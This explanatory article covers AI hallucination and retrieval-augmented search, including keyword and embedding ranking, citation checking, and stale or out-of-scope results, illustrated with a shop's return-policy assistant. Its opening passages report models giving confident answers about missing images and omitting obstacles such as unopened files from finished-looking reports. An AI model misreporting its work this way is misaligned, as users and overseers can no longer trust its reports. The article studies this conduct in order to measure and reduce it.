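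When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported one such test, in which it removed all the images from a set of questions about scientific charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. A model could plausibly learn to guess if every chart question in its training came with a chart and only an answer could earn a reward. GPT-5's result suggests that better training can remove most of the problem.

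But the improvement doesn't necessarily carry over to other tests or later models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but on two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

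OpenAI treats this kind of failure as a matter of honesty as well as accuracy. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a "Broken Search Tool" test under deceptive interactions with users, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "Blocker Deception". A user who receives a finished-looking report cannot easily tell that the assistant never opened one of the files.

A company that replaces its assistant's model with a newer one should therefore repeat its own tests with broken inputs. The company's software runs the tool calls, so it can also detect that a file didn't load and display its own warning, rather than depending on the model to report every failure.

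### Learning to search and call tools

Deciding when to search takes partly the same skill as deciding when to abstain. A model that overestimates its knowledge will skip searches it needs, and one that underestimates its knowledge will waste time and money on unnecessary searches.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in *Search-R1* to teach small models to search. The model could write a search query at any point while working on a question. Software then added the three best-matching Wikipedia passages to the context window, and the model could continue reasoning, search again or answer. The researchers rewarded the model when its final answer matched the reference answer. They gave it no examples of good searches, so it learned by trial and error which queries tended to lead to a matching answer.

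With this training, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights answered about 43% of questions correctly, averaged over seven question sets. A model of the same size that received the results of a single search but not the training answered about 30% correctly. Some questions required facts from more than one article, and for these a second query based on the first result is especially useful.

The training algorithm excluded the retrieved passages when calculating how to change the weights, so it trained the model to write better queries and answers, not to learn the text of Wikipedia.

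The reward gives no credit for "I couldn't find this", which is the flaw Kalai and colleagues describe. They point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model that finds no clear answer still gains by inventing one. A developer who wants an assistant to search well and report failed searches has to reward both, and include training questions that the collection can't answer.

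A model also needs some stored knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

A model can make two kinds of mistake when it calls a company's own tools. It can get the format wrong, for example by leaving out the order number. Software can detect this at once and return an error, so the mistake is easy to train against and to catch in use. The model can also write a valid call with the wrong value, such as the number of the customer's previous order, and the database will return a real record with no error. To train against this, a developer needs practice tasks with known correct values, or a test database in which a grader can check the final result.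 Such practice makes mistakes rarer, but checking a call's format still won't show whether the model chose the right order.

### Keeping to the supplied text

After a successful lookup, the model may have two versions of a fact, one in its weights and one in the context window. If it saw "30 days" in thousands of return policies during training, it may write "30" even when the retrieved document says 45.

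In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer from a supplied passage rather than from memory. They altered passages to contradict facts the models had likely learned. For each question, they prepared one answer that followed the passage and another that followed the model's memory, and trained the model to prefer the first. On their tests, open-weight models' scores for keeping to the supplied text rose by 35% to 280% relative to their scores before training.

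False passages suit this experiment because they reveal which source the model relied on. If the passage and the model's memory agreed, a correct answer could have come from either. But using false passages also means the training rewards a model for repeating something untrue. That is the right behaviour for a shop's assistant if the shop keeps its documents current, since the shop decides its own return policy. If the assistant receives last year's handbook, a model with this training will give last year's rule more reliably than one without it.

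A developer could train the model further on conflicting documents and reward it for checking dates and pointing out contradictions. That would help when both the old and the new handbook are in the context window. If only the old one is there and nothing in it shows that the rule has changed, the model cannot discover the 45-day window. And without access to the order database, even a perfectly trained assistant could only tell the customer that it cannot check when he bought his boots.

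## How retrieval with citations produces a sourced answer

Retrieval puts the 45-day rule into the context window. When a customer asks a question, software searches the shop's documents and gives the model the best-matching passages. The model writes its answer from them and notes which passage supports each statement. Most of this process happens before the model starts writing, so a good answer depends heavily on ordinary search technology.

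Suppose the customer writes, "Can I get a refund on boots I bought 34 days ago?"

### Finding the right passages

The shop's software first splits its documents into passages, often of a few hundred words each. A very short passage might include "within 45 days" but lose the heading "Members", while a long one might mix returns with delivery and gift cards and match no question well. Developers often let neighbouring passages overlap by a sentence or two, and attach the document's title and date to each. The software prepares these passages when the shop adds or changes a document, not when a customer asks a question. Say the shop ends up with 1,000 passages.

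The older way to search them is by keyword. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still in wide use, scores a passage by adding up one term for each word in the question:

score = Σ IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average length of all passages. The constants k₁ and b are typically about 1.2 and 0.75. Repeating a word raises the score by less each time, so a page that repeats "refund" fifty times gains little. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If n of the N passages contain the word, then

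IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The passage with the 45-day rule mentions "refund" twice and "days" once, but it says "goods" and "purchase" where the customer wrote "boots" and "bought". A guide to waterproofing leather mentions "boots" three times. If both passages are of average length, and very common words such as "can" are left aside, they score as follows:

| Word | Passages containing it | IDF | 45-day rule | Waterproofing guide |
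|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 60 | 2.81 | 3.86 | 0 |
| days | 200 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |
| boots | 20 | 3.89 | 0 | 6.11 |
| Total | | | 5.47 | 6.11 |

By keywords alone, the waterproofing guide wins.

Embeddings are a way around this. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, and its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software computes a list for every passage in advance and one for the question when it arrives. It then compares them by cosine similarity:

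cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. Lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and lists at right angles have a similarity of 0. In a toy version with two numbers per list, the question might be (0.6, 0.8), the 45-day rule (0.8, 0.6) and the waterproofing guide (1, 0). The rule then has a similarity of 0.96 to the question and the guide 0.60, even though the rule never mentions boots.

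Embeddings are weaker on exact strings. A customer who asks about product BX-4471 may get a passage about BX-4417, whereas a keyword search would find the right code. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results. The two kinds of score are on different scales, so a common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each passage's position in the two lists:

merged score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

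If the 45-day rule ranks fourth by keywords and first by embeddings, its merged score is 1/64 + 1/61, or 0.0320. A waterproofing guide that ranks first by keywords and twelfth by embeddings scores 1/61 + 1/72, or 0.0303, and drops below the rule.

Finally, a re-ranking model processes the question together with each of the top 50 or so passages and scores how well the passage answers it. This usually works better than comparing two lists of numbers that the software computed separately. For example, the re-ranker can give a low score to a passage on refunds for cancelled deliveries when the customer wants to return boots. Re-ranking a large collection would be too slow, because every passage has to be processed again for each new question. The best five or so passages then go to the model that writes the answer. The old 30-day rule could easily be among them if nobody has removed it, since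 it covers the same subject in nearly the same words.

### Writing the answer

The software labels each passage, for example P1 or P2, and adds instructions for the model, typically to answer only from the passages, put a label after each claim, and say so if the passages don't contain the answer. The model might write, "Members can return goods within 45 days of purchase (P1), so you are still in time if you are a member." The shop's website then turns P1 into a link.

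The software can check each citation against the passages it supplied, so it can easily catch and reject an invented source, such as P9 when there is no P9. It is much harder to catch a citation to a real passage that doesn't support the claim.

A single search may not be enough. The first results might state the 45-day rule but not whether it covers purchases from before 1 November. An agent, a model that can keep calling tools until it finishes a task, can read those results and search again for the start date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual accuracy tests from Google, includes questions that usually need several searches, such as which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. On these questions, 15 models averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches each. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged only 3.4, so choosing good queries seems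 to matter more than making many of them. Each extra search also takes time and costs money.

A shop with few documents can skip the search. If its whole returns policy is 5,000 tokens long, placing it before each question costs about 10 cents at the OpenAI prices given earlier, or 1 cent from the cache. The model then receives the relevant passage and any exceptions elsewhere in the policy, which a search could miss. The software can still label each section so that the model can cite it.

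However, a model can have the whole text and still stray from it. In the grounding part of FACTS, each model received a document of up to 32,000 tokens and was told to use nothing else. The best score was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks called for long answers, which give a model many chances to add unsupported claims.

### What search adds for the same model

The fairest way to measure the benefit of search is to give one model the same questions with search on and off. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such a test, which used three sets of prompts: LongFact-Concepts, on broad subjects; LongFact-Objects, on specific people, places and things; and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. A grading model, o3, listed the factual claims in each response and checked them in batches of ten with its own web browser.

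OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show the share of claims that were false. Each cell below gives the rate without browsing, then the rate with it.

| Model | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
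| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Search helped most with biographies, which depend on dates, places and job titles that a model may have seen only a few times in training. It removed about three-quarters of gpt-5-thinking's errors on them and more than four-fifths of o4-mini's. The models had less room to improve on broad concepts, where o4-mini did slightly worse with search than without it.

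Training also made a large difference. On biographies, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without a browser than o3 made with one (3.7% against 5.7%), and gpt-5-thinking with a browser had the lowest error rate. A company that can have only a better model or a search tool might therefore choose the model for questions like these, though the search tool would be far more useful for questions about its own return policy.

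A 1% error rate per claim also means that a biography containing 30 claims has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of including at least one error, if errors are independent.

These rates don't apply to other kinds of question. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims contained an error even with browsing on. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in five fields, including tax, law and current events. The 2026 cards deliberately use harder prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts that included conversations where users had flagged mistakes. Because this compares two models, it doesn't show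 how much search contributed.

The FACTS scores are easy to misread for a similar reason. These are from December 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models:

| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
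| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

The two columns use different questions, so the differences between them, 52 points for GPT-5 mini and less than one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, do not measure how much search helped. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all answered wrongly without search. For the search test, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and two of the four groups of questions included only those that a Gemini model had failed even with search.

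The one direct comparison reported used an early version of the largest group of search questions. The Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. The gain was small, probably because each question required the model to identify one thing before it could look up another. The models were also much weaker than current ones.

The models' rankings within each column are still informative. Of the 15 models, GPT-5 mini ranked 14th from memory but 7th with search, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 2nd from memory but 13th with search. Knowing many facts and looking them up well are therefore fairly separate abilities. GPT-5 mini also declined to answer 68% of the memory questions, which fits Jackson and colleagues' suggestion that models that know less but rarely guess may suit systems with tools.

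### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall and citation precision measure whether a reader could check the answer, which none of these scores do. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose the shop's assistant has three passages. P1 is the members' return rule, P2 is a page of questions and answers about that rule, and P3 is about exchanging goods for another size. It gives the customer an answer with five claims:

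| Claim | Citations | Which of them support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Members can return goods within 45 days. | P1, P2 | Both |
| The rule started on 1 November 2026. | P1 | P1 |
| It also covers goods bought in October. | P2 | P2 |
| The refund goes to the original card. | P3 | None |
| The money arrives within five working days. | None | None |

The sources support three of the five claims, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the five citations support their claims, so citation precision is 80%.

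An assistant can score well on one measure by doing badly on the other. If it cited all three passages after every claim, recall would still be 60%, but only 4 of the 15 citations would be useful, for a precision of 27%. If it cited P1 for the first claim and nothing else, precision would be 100% and recall 20%.

Some claims need support from two passages. One might give the number of days and another the date the rule begins, so neither supports the full claim alone. Evaluators have to decide whether to count such citations as correct, and published precision scores may differ partly because evaluators decide differently.

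### Correct, supported and derived from the source

The last two claims in the example may well be true. The shop probably refunds the original card, but the assistant did not cite a page that confirms it. A supported claim can also be false, as when the cited page is out of date, so accuracy and support need separate tests.

Testing whether the model took its answer from the source is harder. Before 1 November, an assistant could have answered "30 days" from memory and linked to the returns page, which also gave 30 days. The answer would have been correct and fully supported by the page. But after the shop changed the page to 45 days, the assistant might have kept answering "30 days" because it had never based its answer on the page.

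Developers can check for this by editing a test copy of the source page. If the copy now reads "52 days" and the assistant still answers "45", it got the number from somewhere else. Context-DPO applies the same idea with false passages, but to train a model rather than test it.

Software can also insert the fact. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) trained small models to stop mid-sentence and output a query, such as one for the population of Paris. Software looks up the value in a database and inserts it, with a mark that shows where it came from. The database supplied 22% of the tokens in their test texts on general subjects and 13% in those on medicine. If a lookup fails, the model completes the sentence from memory, but the software can still tell this case from a successful lookup.

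This method suits facts with a fixed form, such as a date or a price. It would be harder to apply to a return policy with several conditions and exceptions. The model could also insert the correct value and then write something false about it in the next sentence.

### How an automatic support checker works

A company with thousands of conversations a day can't have employees check every citation, so it may use another model as a support checker. The checker typically works in these steps:

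1. It splits the answer into separate claims.
2. It collects the passages that the answer cites for each claim.
3. It judges whether those passages support the claim.
4. Software combines the results into scores such as citation recall, or flags an answer that contains an unsupported claim.

HallOumi, a checker made by the AI start-up Oumi, also explains each decision. A newer version, HallOumi++, has more detailed labels, including "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge". These help because "unsupported" covers very different cases. For example, "You are still in time" is a simple inference from 34 and 45, whereas "the money arrives within five working days" may be an invention.

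Checkers sometimes accept unsupported claims and reject supported ones. A checker might accept "customers can return goods within 45 days" because the passage is about 45-day returns, and miss that the policy applies only to members. It might also accept a true claim that isn't in the passage because it learned the fact in training. It might reject "It also covers goods bought in October" if splitting the answer into claims has left it unclear what "it" refers to.

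A checker's small errors add up when an answer passes only if every claim in it is supported. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims would fail 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of fully supported five-claim answers. Scores for individual claims are less affected.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI found that its factual accuracy grader agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more of the real errors. That grader checked claims against the web, not against a given passage, but the accuracy of a tool that checks whether a passage supports a claim is also hard to establish without careful human work.

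### Citations in public search products

Public AI search tools apply the same basic method as the shop's assistant to a much larger and messier collection. Three studies since early 2025 have tested the tools' citations.

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Gemini. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, 1,600 queries in all, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The tool had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

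The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. They invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee correct citations. The test measures only whether the tools can find the origin of a known text, not how often they answer ordinary questions correctly. But it shows that a tool with live search can still fail at a task that a conventional search engine handled easily.

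The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC studied answers to news questions later that year. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The results, listed in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, were:

- 45% of answers had at least one significant problem.
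- 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions.
- 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.
- Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

Serious sourcing problems were about one and a half times as common as major factual ones. The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the EBU warns against comparing the two sets of results directly. Human experts made these judgments, which avoids the weaknesses of automatic checkers. But what counts as a "significant problem" depends on editorial standards, and broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies credit their work.

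In the third study, conducted for the *New York Times* (April 2026), Oumi used the SimpleQA questions to test Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi examined 4,326 searches in two rounds, one in October, when Gemini 2 wrote the summaries, and one in February, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. An OpenAI model judged whether each summary answered the question correctly, and HallOumi++ checked every claim against the linked text.

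| | Gemini 2, October 2025 | Gemini 3, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct summaries not fully supported by their links | 37% | 56% |
| Summaries both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

Oumi reports the 39%, and the 54% is the product of the two figures above it (0.85 × 0.63). Gemini 3's summaries were right more often, but a reader was less likely to be able to confirm everything in them. FACTS has a similar pattern for two related models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, but 5 points lower when it had to keep to a document. Neither study establishes why. Newer models may rely more on memory or add more details that need support.

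Some of the errors happened after Google had found a good source. For a question about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it found the right website, which listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but still answered in its summary that there was no record of his induction. For a question about when the Bob Marley Museum opened, it linked to sources with different years and answered 1987 instead of 1986.

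For the 56% figure, a summary failed if any claim in it lacked support, including side details that the user hadn't asked about, so a correct answer may have had a source even when its summary failed. Of the individual claims, 67% had support. Oumi compared the claims only with the page titles, addresses and specific text fragments that Google's links pointed to, so some "unsupported" claims may have had support elsewhere on the same page.

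Google's spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection is strong, since SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and the error rate on everyday searches is probably lower than 9%. The first seems less important. Google prefers a corrected version of the test, but Oumi notes that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. Neither objection explains why support fell between the two rounds, which used the same kind of question.

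The checker's reliability is a more serious concern. Oumi checked HallOumi by hand on 25 accurate summaries and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but the sample was small, and Oumi sells tools for building such checkers. Oumi also couldn't see what text Google had given Gemini. A shop that tests its own assistant can avoid this problem by having its software record exactly which passages the model received for each answer.

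## How retrieval fails: stale, out-of-scope and missing results

With such a record, the shop can often find out why an answer was wrong. Sometimes the model misread a good passage. Other times the search returned a rule the shop has since replaced (a stale result), a true passage about another year, region, product or person (an out-of-scope result), or nothing that answers the question (a missing result). Fixing one of these search problems can easily cause another. For example, a filter strict enough to keep out every old page will probably keep out some good ones too.

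### When the old rule ranks first

On 20 November 2026 a member asks the shop's assistant, "Can I get a refund on boots I bought 34 days ago?" He bought them on 17 October. The rule changed on 1 November, but nobody removed the old page from the search index, which now holds both versions:

- "You can get a refund on anything you bought in the last 30 days. The refund covers the full price."
- "From 1 November 2026, members may return goods for a refund within 45 days of purchase. The refund covers the full price."

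The BM25 keyword formula gives each passage 3.86 points for "refund" and 1.61 for "days", if both passages are of average length. The old page also contains "bought", which adds 2.30 points if 100 of the shop's 1,000 passages contain that word, so the old page ranks higher. The embedding search also ranks the old page higher if its list is (0.69, 0.72) in the two-number example used earlier.

| Passage | Keyword score | Similarity | In force from | In force until |
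|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7.77 | 0.99 | 1 March 2024 | 31 October 2026 |
| 45 days | 5.47 | 0.96 | 1 November 2026 | No end date |

The old page ranks first in both searches because its wording is closer to the customer's. Neither formula uses the dates in the last two columns. A model that receives only the top passage will refuse the refund.

The shop can fix this with a hard filter, a condition that a passage must meet before the software scores it. Here, the rule must have been in force on 20 November, so the filter removes the old page however well it matches.

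Someone still has to choose which date the filter uses. If it used the purchase date, 17 October, it would keep the old rule and remove the new one. That would be wrong for this shop, because its new rule also covers goods bought in October, but it might be right for an insurer, because the terms in force on the day of an accident often govern the claim.

### Stale results

Stale results often come from an update that adds new text but leaves some of the old text in place. Suppose the software split the old policy into 12 numbered passages and splits the new one into nine. If it overwrites passages by number, old passages 10 to 12 stay in the index. A web search tool may also return a cached page, which is a copy that a server stored earlier. Undated copies are the hardest to find. For example, a staff memo that quotes the 30-day rule stays the same when the official page is replaced.

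One symptom is that customers get different answers to the same question, because small changes in wording change which version ranks first.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured the problem using Wikipedia. They compared monthly snapshots from 2024, found sentences where a fact had changed, and had a language model write a question about each change, with a current and an outdated answer. This produced 96,124 questions, and they used 10,000 of them for testing. Their search collection held both current and past versions of the articles.

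An ordinary keyword search put a document with the current answer in its top five results for 87% of questions, and a document with an outdated answer for 88%. When the researchers lowered each document's score according to its age, outdated documents appeared for only 50% of questions, but current ones appeared for only 70%. Age is a poor guide to whether a document is still valid, since a page can be old because nobody has needed to change it. Better embeddings didn't solve the problem either, because the embedding model that found more current passages also found more outdated ones.

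The researchers also tested how one outdated passage affects the answer. They first gave each model a passage with the current answer and two passages on similar subjects that didn't contain it. Then they added the outdated passage.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% → 80.8% | 4.3% → 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% → 68.5% | 4.9% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% → 53.7% | 4.1% → 19.9% |

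Merely irrelevant passages did much less harm. Raising their number from two to six cost Llama 3.1 70B less than half a percentage point.

The models made these mistakes even though the prompt included today's date, the date each passage was last changed, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. The order of the passages also mattered, and the better order depended on the model. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions correctly when the current passage came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the current passage last, answering 70% correctly compared with 42% when it came first. A company that changes its model should therefore test the order again.

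These are small or medium-sized models from 2024, and current models are probably much better at comparing two dates. The findings about search are less likely to be outdated, because a stronger model doesn't change what a keyword search returns.

The most direct fix is to delete old passages as well as add new ones. Before the software stores a new version of a document, it should remove every passage from the old one. It should also compare the index with the company's document store from time to time and remove passages from documents that are no longer there. This takes little work, but if the document store is offline and returns an empty list, the software may delete the whole index. It should therefore stop and alert someone before any unusually large deletion.

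Deletion can also remove a rule that still applies. The shop's old page was the only one that said non-members have 30 days, and the new page covers only members. Somebody has to write a current page for non-members before the old one is deleted. An organisation that gets questions about past rules should keep the old page with an end date and have the filter exclude it from ordinary searches.

Validity dates take more staff time, because someone has to enter them and decide what to do with undated documents. Including undated documents keeps the memo in the results, while excluding them may remove the only page on a subject. The date of the last edit isn't a safe substitute, since correcting a typo in an old policy makes it look new. The tool can fetch the live version of a cached web page before answering, but this takes longer and fails if the site is down.

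### Out-of-scope results

Deleting old versions doesn't help when the wrong passage is still accurate for the year or country it covers. A company's 2024 accounts remain accurate after it publishes those for 2025, and its German return rule is right for Germany. Such documents often share nearly all their wording, so their similarity scores are close. If a passage is separated from its heading, such as "Germany", nothing may be left to distinguish it from the others. The resulting answer contains a figure that appears in a real document but applies to the wrong year or country.

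The AI company Seekr tested this with 80 questions about financial statements from the US Treasury. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports these scores:

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

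The last row counts only questions that the models answered. According to the study, most of the large drop in that row came from the search choosing the wrong statement. The smaller drop in the middle row happened even though the model had the correct statement. Seekr traced which source had shaped each answer and found that models sometimes had the right document but used a similar one instead.

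With 80 questions, the middle row is a net loss of eight correct answers for Llama and four for Qwen, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Both models date from 2024. Seekr also has a commercial interest in the result, since it tells companies on its blog that they need "visibility into every influence on every output". But the pattern fits what Ouyang and colleagues found in a much larger test, where a similar passage with a different answer did far more harm than an irrelevant one.

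Law has the same problem with regions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. The tools were Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, both from large legal database companies, and STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers helped to build.

| Tool | All answers correct | "Yes" answers that were correct | True "yes" cases found |
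|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

A tool that answered "yes" every time would have scored 50%. The two commercial tools had nearly opposite faults. When the question was whether a state may recover overpaid food assistance from a person's unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI wrongly answered "yes" for Alaska and cited unrelated sections of Alaska law, while Lexis+ AI wrongly left Alabama off its list of states that may.

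The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial tools. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background that the other tools received. The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled over several months, also had gaps. For example, it missed five states with programmes or laws that help unemployed people start businesses. Correcting such gaps raised STARA's score to 92%, but the researchers rechecked only STARA's apparent errors, so the other two scores may be too low.

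STARA's design suggests a repair. Before searching, it attaches to each provision the definitions, cross-references and higher-level provisions that it depends on. A shop can do the same with headings, and can store the country, product and type of customer as separate fields. Hard filters on these fields then work like the filter on dates. (A filter on what the user may see uses the same mechanism for a different purpose.)

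Again, a filter can hide the right answer. STARA used keyword filters to make the search affordable, and Afane and colleagues warn that these can exclude valid provisions. A field with one value per document also can't represent "all of the EU except Denmark", so someone has to design the fields around the company's actual rules.

The software also needs a value to filter on, such as the customer's country or membership. It can take this from the account record if there is one. Otherwise, the assistant should ask. In Vals AI's food assistance tests, letting models ask follow-up questions helped far more than web search did. But needless questions annoy people, so the assistant should ask only when the answer depends on the reply. For example, it should ask a customer returning boots about membership only if they bought them 31 to 45 days ago, because both return rules give the same answer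 outside that period.

### Missing results

A search can fail to return the answer because the collection doesn't contain it or because the search didn't find it. The customer can't tell which happened, but the company needs to know, because it has to write a new page in the first case and improve its search in the second. An employee who knows the subject can usually find out by looking for the page by hand.

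Embeddings have a mathematical limit that makes some misses unavoidable. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a search that returns the k best matches from n documents, using lists of d numbers. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents, some question should return exactly that set, with each document in it scoring at least 2γ higher than any document outside it. The lists for two such questions must then lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit into a space with d dimensions. It follows that

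d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

For a shop that retrieves five of its 1,000 passages at a time, C(n, k) is about 8.25 × 10¹². With γ = 0.1, each embedding needs at least 13 numbers, and real ones have hundreds or thousands. To be able to return every possible set of 1,000 documents from a collection of a million, a system needs embeddings of at least 3,296 numbers, which is more than most large search systems use. The true requirements are higher than these minimums.

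Weller and colleagues also found failures on a much easier task. They wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and asked 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?", each with two correct descriptions. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct descriptions into their top 100 results. With only 46 descriptions to search, the best model still got fewer than 60% of the correct ones into its top two results.

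The mathematical limit can't explain the failure on 46 descriptions, because the researchers showed that lists of just 12 numbers are enough to solve that version. The models must have had some other weakness, which better training might remove.

The keyword search method BM25 came close to a perfect score on the same task, but replacing words with synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses") cut its score on the small version by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 descriptions at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. These findings are a good reason to combine keyword and embedding searches and then re-rank the results.

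Re-ranking can't recover a page that neither search found, though, and a search can find the right document but miss the right page. *Measuring and Closing the Retrieval Gap in Financial Question Answering* compares search methods on 150 questions about company filings. Re-ranking helped find the right filing, but the results for finding the right page were still well below those of a perfect search.

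The search method can greatly affect how often even a strong model gives faulty answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, paired four models with two search methods and asked them about European data protection law and a French-language civil code. They counted an answer as faulty if at least one claim in it was unsupported or contradicted. GPT-5 gave faulty answers to 20% of the data protection questions with BM25, a keyword search, and 36% with E5, an embedding search. On the civil code, the figures were 8% and 22%. BM25 did better even though its answers were longer. Neither method is better in general, so a company has to compare them on its own documents.

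Retrieving more passages also reduces misses, but it costs more and gives stale and out-of-scope passages more chances to get in.

### When the model answers anyway

A missing result does little harm if the assistant says it couldn't find the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied how often models do this. It calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

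Models declined to answer less often once they had retrieved text:

| Model | Declined without retrieval | Declined with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Much of this change is good, since retrieval also raised the share of correct answers. But when the text was insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined to answer, especially on questions that required several facts. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident.

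A second model can check whether the passages are sufficient before the assistant answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this correctly for 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. But refusing every question that failed the check would have lost many correct answers, because leading models still answered 35 to 62% of those questions correctly, often by using what they had learned in training. The researchers instead combined a smaller model's check with each answering model's own confidence to decide which questions to answer. The largest gain in the share of answers that were correct ranged from 2 to 10% across models.

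A shop can be stricter, because its model is unlikely to have learned the current return rule in training, so refusing would lose few correct answers. However, the check adds a model call to every question and will sometimes block good answers by mistake.

It also doesn't protect against a stale page. Joren and colleagues deliberately count text as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, because the checker can't verify the answer, so the old 30-day page would pass. If the search returned both pages, the checker might detect the contradiction, since conflicting text counts as insufficient unless something in it resolves the conflict.

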